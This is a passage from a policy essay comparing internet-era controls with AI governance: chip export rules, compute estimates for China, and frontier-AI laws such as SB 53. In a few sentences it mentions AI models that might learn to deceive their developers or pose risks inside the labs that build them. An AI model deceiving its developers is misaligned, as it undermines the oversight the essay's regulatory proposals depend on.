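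Each percentage is relative to that site's own earlier searches, so the gain for XVideos doesn't cancel out the loss for Pornhub. Lang and colleagues think total use probably fell. But Google's figures don't include users' ages, so they can't show whether the laws achieved their purpose of reducing how much pornography children saw. If the children who wanted to see it moved to XVideos and the adults gave up, the laws would have failed even though total use fell.

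The adaptation also lasted. The Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, found that VPN searches stayed high for about 20 weeks after a law took effect and that searches for "free porn" rose and did not fall back. VPN searches may have later returned to normal because people who wanted a VPN had already installed one. When Missouri's rules began in November 2025, VPN searches there quadrupled, according to TechRadar's *Missouri search for VPNs quadruples as age verification laws kick in* (2025).

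The British piracy blocks worked better partly because the ISPs that carried them out served 98% of the market and could block sites without the owners' cooperation. The American age-verification laws rely on each site to check its own visitors, so searches for the site that complied fell by half and users moved to a competitor that ignored the law.

### FOSTA and the closure of Backpage

In April 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 for the first time. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) let victims sue and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent of promoting prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison if the operator recklessly contributed to sex trafficking. Some companies reacted before anyone had enforced the law. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its personal ads section two days after Congress passed the bill.

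The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later examined how prosecutors had used FOSTA. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) lists at least 11 federal cases against people who ran such platforms between 2014 and 2020, but prosecutors charged the new crime in only one. By March 2021, no court had ordered compensation for victims under FOSTA, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that older laws already worked well. They had used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, five days before FOSTA took effect.

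A GAO official told Filter that three years might be too soon to call the law useless to the police. That is fair, and a law can deter people without producing prosecutions. But the deterrence had serious side effects. Many platforms moved abroad, and their customers spread across smaller sites and social media, which made it harder for the police to gather tips and evidence. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that sex workers probably faced more danger after losing the sites where they advertised and shared information, because some had to work on the street.

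The seizure and the law came so close together that nobody can say how much of this each one caused. The seizure alone would have scattered Backpage's users. Craigslist's decision is easier to attribute, because the company gave the law as its reason. It closed ads for people seeking ordinary dates because it couldn't cheaply tell which ones were illegal. Any law that threatens an intermediary with prison for a mistake risks the same result.

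### Enforcement by private agreement

Governments have also persuaded intermediaries to act without passing a law. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a 2011 bill, would have let courts order payment firms, search engines and advertising networks to cut off foreign piracy sites. Millions protested, Wikipedia shut down for a day in January 2012, and Congress dropped the bill.

In *Chokepoints* (2016), Natasha Tusikov writes that much of the bill took effect anyway. Officials in the United States, Britain and the European Commission encouraged large companies, including Google, PayPal, Visa and eBay, to sign non-binding agreements with trademark and copyright owners. Under these agreements, a company could withdraw its services from a website after a complaint, without a court deciding whether the site had broken the law.

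Some of this began before SOPA failed. McCoy and colleagues date the talks between brand owners, payment firms and the White House to 2010, and a trade group announced a shared system for complaints in September 2011. Those talks helped to produce the card-network complaints that closed so many counterfeit shops. No legislature had voted for this control, the most effective in this section. It was fast partly because it skipped the courts, so a wrongly accused shop would have had to argue its case with its own bank. Officials who dislike a lawful business can use the same channel to ask banks to drop it.

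### How far the internet resembles AI

Like the drug evidence, the internet evidence applies best to AI models that stay on their developers' servers, because users have to keep going back to the developer, as a spam pharmacy has to keep going back to its bank. The developer has more power over access than an ISP that blocks a website, because it controls the model itself and not just one route to it.

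A downloaded model is like a film saved to a hard drive. Blocking the website it came from does not remove that copy. Blocking may still make the model harder for other people to find, as the British blocks did with pirated films, but someone who needs only one copy will probably get it.

Businesses that run an open-weight model and sell access to it fall between these cases. Their owners can keep the weights whatever anyone does, but they still need a host, a domain name and usually a way to take payments. "Nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, are an example.

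| How people use the model | What someone can keep refusing | Closest internet case |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Every request | A bank that processes a shop's payments |
| Through a business built on open weights | Hosting, payments, app distribution | A spam pharmacy |
| On the user's own computer | Almost nothing | A film already downloaded |

Even for hosted models, a ban by one developer may achieve little, like the block on The Pirate Bay, after which users went to other sites they already knew. If several developers refused the same fraudster, the result might be closer to that of the later British blocks. But those blocks worked on people who had a decent legal alternative. Someone who wants help with a fraud has none, so he has more reason to keep looking.

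Payment controls apply to a narrower set of AI harms than the spam studies might suggest. They work against people who sell to the public, because a seller has to accept strangers as customers, and one of them can be an investigator. A person who asks a model for help with a poison may be using a free account, and isn't selling anything that an investigator could buy undercover.

Intermediaries also know less about how people use AI than about what a website offers. Anyone can visit a piracy site, so a judge can rule on it once for everybody, but conversations with a chatbot are private and different each time. An ISP can block the whole service but can't pick out one dangerous question, because the traffic is encrypted. Only the company running the model can do that, which makes it a far more important point of control than the ISP, search engine or registrar. The company would also have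 a weaker claim to immunity like Section 230, which protects companies from liability for what other people write, because its own model writes the answers.

The amount of leakage a government can accept also depends on the harm. The British blocks of 2013 and 2014 helped film companies even though plenty of piracy continued, because every pirate who gives up is a possible customer. A similarly leaky control could still be worth having against AI-assisted fraud, but it would do little against a determined attacker who wants help with a biological weapon.

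## Controlling chips and cloud computing

The most effective internet control relied on a few banks that spammers couldn't easily replace. In AI, the companies most like those banks are chip designers and manufacturers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 it began to restrict which chips they can rent in other countries.

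### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the argument that most supporters of chip controls still use. They compared compute on four properties with the other things a developer needs: data, algorithms (the methods for building and training a model) and skilled people.

A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips, which fill a building and draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning a seller can withhold it, because chips are physical objects. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for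 data-centre GPUs when the paper came out.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the first holds only for large sites, since a site with 1,000 chips can look like a supermarket from above. But the comparison with algorithms is convincing and supports the premise that research is a poor target for regulation.

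In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only harmful uses can't prevent the most severe harms, because a stolen or published model runs on few chips and officials would struggle to find every copy. They add that a model can be dangerous inside the company that made it, where it may have access to private code and its own weights. They therefore want regulators to use compute to oversee the development of frontier models too. They admit that small, specialised models may be dangerous while needing little compute, but recommend against regulating small-scale computing.

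### American export controls up to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which technologies companies need a licence to export. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes its first broad AI controls, from October 7, 2022, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The controls also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can regulate exports from a factory in Taiwan.

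Nvidia stayed within the law but used gaps in the export rules, much as methamphetamine producers used a form of ephedrine that a law had missed. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exchanged data with each other above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by basing the limit mainly on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that fell below the new limit.

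In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. The next month it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. On the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could break American law.

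BIS then loosened its policy for buyers in China. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse any application to sell them Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, an independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

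The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A company in Shanghai could therefore get an H200 more easily for a data centre at home than for one it owned in Malaysia. That is hard to justify as security policy, since American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

Renting chips was a simpler option for Chinese companies. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. A company that couldn't buy 10,000 H100s could therefore lawfully rent them from a data centre abroad.

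According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

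An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several of the operator's data centres. The rule treats data centres as linked, and counts their chips together, if they form a network that shares resources, balances workloads and copies data as a single system. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for a permitted purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

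Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that the data-centre rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

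Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights aren't published). American export law therefore still covers the chips that could train such a model but no longer specifically controls its weights. This changed little in practice, because BIS never enforced that control and developers have their own reasons to guard their weights.

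Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works because operators have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, though it would matter much less to an operator content with its old chips.

BIS chose a much broader target for the rule than particular harms such as weapons research. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which BIS writes that it wants to undermine the ability of companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. A Chinese laboratory working on cancer drugs faces the same limit as one working for the army. For Chinese companies, the rule is close to a general restriction on AI development, enforced through access to chips.

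### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so BIS uses the number format that gives the highest TPP. The speeds in the first three rows below come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the speed of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, comes from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

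| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | About 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | About 222 |
| Rubin | 50,000 × 4 | 200,000 | About 60 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a single rack would exceed the limit. The figure for Rubin's speed may be too high, because it is Nvidia's rating for running models and BIS doesn't count calculations that a chip skips. Even at two-thirds of that speed, two racks would exceed the limit.

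The limit is low compared with what frontier developers use, but ordinary businesses such as banks and carmakers could probably do most of what they need below it. In the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training, an H100 runs at half the speed shown in the table. At 40% of that lower speed, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the amount at which a developer must notify the European Commission.

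A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. To train one large model on all 7,000, it would have to connect the sites, which is slow and might make them count as "linked" under the rule. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy and answer different users. The rule therefore restricts training models more than using them.

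### Checking who the customer is

Licensing depends on data centres knowing their customers. A rule that punishes companies only for what they know can reward them for not finding out, as CompuServe and Prodigy found in the 1990s, so BIS also requires "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns them directly or indirectly. The operator is mostly what Kraakman calls a bouncer, because it has to check where a customer's parent company is based and add up the computing power it sells to such customers, but doesn't have to judge what they are computing.

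That makes the check cheap and protects customers' privacy, but a determined customer can get around it. A reseller in Singapore might rent chips and pass them on to a company in Shenzhen. A start-up can also move its headquarters abroad. For example, the Chinese-founded AI company Manus moved to Singapore in 2025. Whether such a company still counts as Chinese depends on who owns it, which can be hard to discover if the owners are investment funds.

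In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed broader checks, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report when one of them trained a large model that could help hackers. The November 2026 rule covers only customers from particular countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for customer checks even if the government doesn't intend to block anyone, because officials otherwise can't know how China is using compute or how companies avoid the existing rules. This seems right, since identity records would burden honest customers much less than refusals do, and without them nobody can tell whether the chip limits work.

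### Checks built into the chips

Some researchers want chips to enforce the rules themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

- A chip could communicate at full speed with only a fixed number of others, so that buyers could run small jobs but couldn't build a huge cluster.
- A chip could need a renewed digital licence to keep working.
- A large training run could require permission from several parties, each holding a digital key.

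None of these tools is ready. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that some of their ideas were in pilot projects while others needed fundamental research. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found such tools unreliable.

Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the reply only makes a chip appear further away, so a smuggler would have to steal the key to make it appear closer.

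By late 2025, Nvidia had built location-checking software for its chips, but customers could choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The checks could locate only chips whose owners let them connect to the internet, but if a chip stopped responding, officials would have a reason to inspect in person.

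Such features may also put off honest buyers. In July 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it didn't. Buyers in Brazil or India might have the same worry, and they could instead buy chips from Huawei that Washington can't disable.

### How much compute China can get

Chip smuggling is hard to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. Johnson reports that a single firm, Singapore-based Megaspeed, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. American officials suspect the company, but their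 suspicion doesn't prove that the chips went there.

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute vary with what they count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. By its figures China has about a fifth of the world total, but that includes data centres that do no AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) counted only large AI clusters and found that China had about 15% of their total performance in early 2025, against 75% for the United States. That study could identify only a minority of the world's clusters, and it predates the latest construction boom.

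The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so it mainly lacks good chips.

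Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets from Chinese factories, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

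Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Better training methods explain only part of this. Even if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, they would cut it by only about half in seven months. Chinese companies have also copied American models by training on their answers, and rented chips abroad.

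The November rule targets those rented chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the chips entirely. This estimate could be biased in either direction. Moonshot gains if Washington thinks the rule will hurt Chinese companies less, or if Beijing thinks it will hurt them more, and nobody can tell which audience the sources had in mind. The rule is only weeks old, so there are no figures yet on its effects.

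### Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics say the controls have created a protected market for Nvidia's competitors. If Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, few would buy Huawei's. The extra research and development that Clayton and colleagues found at Chinese firms is starting to produce results. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that the Chinese chip company Iluvatar CoreX published tests in which its newest chip beat the H200 on selected measures. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, companies already run popular models on Chinese chips and have begun to train new ones on them. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*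 examines that claim. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American controls.

Supporters reply that China was trying to replace American chips long before 2022 and would have kept trying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) notes that Beijing orders and pays Chinese firms to work towards self-sufficiency. Supporters also point out that Huawei can't meet existing demand. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

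The controls include two kinds of ban with different effects on Huawei, though both sides tend to treat them as a single policy. A ban on selling chips makes Chinese customers buy from Huawei, which gives it money and experience, so the critics are probably right about that ban. The supporters are probably right about a ban on selling chipmaking equipment and memory, which limits how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. The strongest evidence for the supporters' view is that Huawei has plenty of eager customers and too few chips to sell them. Somala and Bye likewise find that the controls hold back the changes that would help Huawei most.

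A government could let companies sell China finished chips but not the machines that make them, as the United States began to do with the H200. But China would gain a lot of computing power at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Any harm to Huawei from losing customers, by contrast, would take years and might never come, because Beijing can tell Chinese companies to buy from Huawei anyway.

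The equipment controls will probably weaken too. Huawei is developing a way to stack circuits vertically that would avoid the need for ASML's best machines, and Epoch AI expects the first AI chip made this way in 2030. If that works, the controls will have delayed China by some years but left it with a chip industry that Washington can no longer cut off. Whether the delay is worth that depends on how much AI matters before 2030. The delay is very valuable if the most dangerous models will arrive within a few years, but in a long, slow competition China's independent chip industry is the greater concern.

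### How better methods weaken a limit

Officials don't have to revise a TPP limit when chips get faster, as they would a limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia makes a chip twice as fast, half as many reach the limit. But officials still have to lower the limit as training methods improve, as with the cap in the pause button proposal.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the formula is:

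limit after t years = limit today ÷ rᵗ

With r = 3, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, BIS would have to cut its limit from 12,000,000 TPP to 4,000,000 (about 250 H100s) after one year, and to about 1,300,000 (84 H100s) after two. Many universities and ordinary businesses use that many chips, so lowering the limit to keep up with better methods affects more and more customers whom nobody meant to restrict.

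People often confuse the cost of training a model with the price of running it. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, which is far faster than the average.

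This doesn't mean that training needs 13 times less compute each year, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies compete, and when developers spend more on training a small model so that it will be cheap to run. Lower running costs weaken a different part of the November rule, because a Chinese company that rents chips just below the limit can serve more customers every year, even if it can't train larger models.

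Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, is more relevant to the training question. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses on its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that these losses had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

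Better methods are a likely reason, although a sudden increase in compute could also lower the loss. If methods explain most of the drop, a factor of 3 a year is probably too low for the leading companies, and fixed limits will become outdated sooner. But companies don't publish their best methods immediately. OpenAI's progress will affect a limit on Chinese customers only when those customers discover, copy or steal the methods behind it. Until then, that progress mostly widens the American lead.

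### Whether researchers can replace chips

A company that loses chips might make up for them by hiring more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies' mix of researchers and research compute changed as the relative cost of the two changed. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which economists also used to predict how well Germany would cope without Russian gas.

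Their two models gave opposite results. In the first, which counted raw compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means that researchers can replace chips fairly easily. The second accounted for the fact that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest AI models, and so become more expensive every year. In that model the elasticity was about zero, which means that researchers can't replace chips at all.

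Suppose a company depends equally on researchers and chips and loses 90% of its chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.6, its research output falls by a little over half, and it can recover by employing about two and a half times as many researchers. If the elasticity is zero, its output falls by 90%, and hiring more researchers won't help.

Ten years of data from four companies is too little to settle which answer is right, and outsiders have to estimate much of what those companies spend. The second model seems closer to how frontier laboratories work, because a method that helps a small AI system often does nothing for a large one. DeepSeek's success with relatively few chips is some evidence for the first model.

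Whether researchers can do without chips also matters for the claim that controlling access leaves research alone. If they can't, a chip limit restricts research almost as directly as a ban would, much as Schedule I restricted the study of LSD without censoring papers. If they can, research continues but the limit achieves less. Companies now also use AI models as researchers, and because those models need chips too, chips are harder to replace than the older data suggest.

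## Regulating the companies that build frontier models

The companies that train frontier models can see what a model is able to do before anyone else uses it, so they know much more about the risks than chip sellers, who usually know little about what buyers will do with the chips. There are also few enough of these companies for a government to supervise each one.

### Company, model or use

A law on frontier AI needs a trigger, or a condition that decides whom it covers. The trigger can describe a company, a model or a use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it should describe the company, or "entity". Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to spend that much this year. They think five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

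The best-known American proposal to regulate developers based on the models they train was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and lawmakers later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three arguments for compute thresholds: training compute is fairly easy to measure, it is strongly correlated with what a model can do, and a high threshold exempts smaller developers.

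In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it works. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the computing a model does while answering. A small version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Caputo (2025) likewise warns that rules based on pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, will weaken as companies rely more on other methods.

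Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include a failed run that had to be restarted, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. They also ask what happens if a company uses a covered model to find a better design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Each American state could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

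A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as deceiving its developer. But then a company could avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities, much as early online services could reduce their liability by not reading what users posted.

Use triggers have the opposite problem of covering too many people. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, would have required written risk assessments for any AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small business might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The business also couldn't do much about the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan most. If a model learned during training to deceive people, the businesses using it would be unlikely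 to notice.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $1 billion a year spent on AI development | Covers unreleased models, security and staff | Misses dangerous models that cost little to make |
| Model | 10²⁶ training calculations | Fairly easy to measure | Misses small models that gain ability in other ways |
| Use | AI that affects hiring or lending | Fits the rule to the setting | Burdens many ordinary businesses |

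A company could try to escape a spending trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious among so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models, and suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

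Their argument is most convincing for risks that don't come from any single model, such as a company failing to protect a training method that a foreign government then steals, or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. A rule on how a company guards its methods affects that company's researchers, but not universities or small laboratories. The evidence on "secret sauce" also supports such a rule better than it supports the premise that research is easy to copy, since a method is easy to copy only once it gets out.

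### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a company as a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and as a "large frontier developer" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law triggered by a company's model, but with duties that cover the whole company, could be a sensible intermediate step.

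Large frontier developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger

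Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such risks.

The revenue test can miss a well-funded company that has no sales. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $2 billion in April 2025 without having sold anything. Such a company could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as large. A test based on spending would cover it once it spent enough.

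*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The law itself sets no safety standard. It is meant to produce evidence for later rules, because legislating too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

One public dispute over the law is about whether OpenAI kept its own commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released several models without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.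 It had assessed the models under an older internal framework that has no category for loss of control, and had given GPT-6 Astra that framework's highest rating for hacking ability.

The missing tiers look like a clear breach of the framework if it required OpenAI to publish them, but the case is much weaker if OpenAI only had to assign them. The Midas Project can't take the question to court, because only California's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law, which gives companies a reason to promise less because they can be fined for missing a detailed assessment they promised.

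### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

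The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document how it works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

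| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Strictest duties start at | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same | 10²⁵ calculations, or by decision of the Commission |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

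For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe and $1 million in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change a decision about a model worth billions, so the state laws depend mostly on publicity and the risk that the evidence will be used in a lawsuit.

The EU can also update its threshold more easily as training methods improve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, notes that the European Commission can itself change the figure, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The center wants Congress to replace the competing definitions with a national one based on dangerous capabilities.

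### The voluntary federal approach

The US government has chosen to ask companies to cooperate. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that by May 2026 five developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review models before release.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds a second review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A developer may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together.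 The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models.

The review is therefore narrow as well as voluntary. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses wouldn't qualify for review, and a research prototype that a company never planned to share might never reach the 30-day stage. The public also can't judge how thorough the reviews are, because the White House had no plans to publish the framework for them, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

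On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

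Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies have a reason to watch their rivals, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they have little power to stop each other, and a company that reports a rival gives that rival a reason to look for problems at the company in return.

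Lawfare describes a stronger version that officials have considered, a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, a federal agency would supervise it, and members could appeal to the agency and then to the courts. The companies might write rules that suit themselves. Lawfare argues that carefully designed governance can prevent this, but with perhaps ten members, a few large ones could easily dominate the organisation.

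### Harm before release

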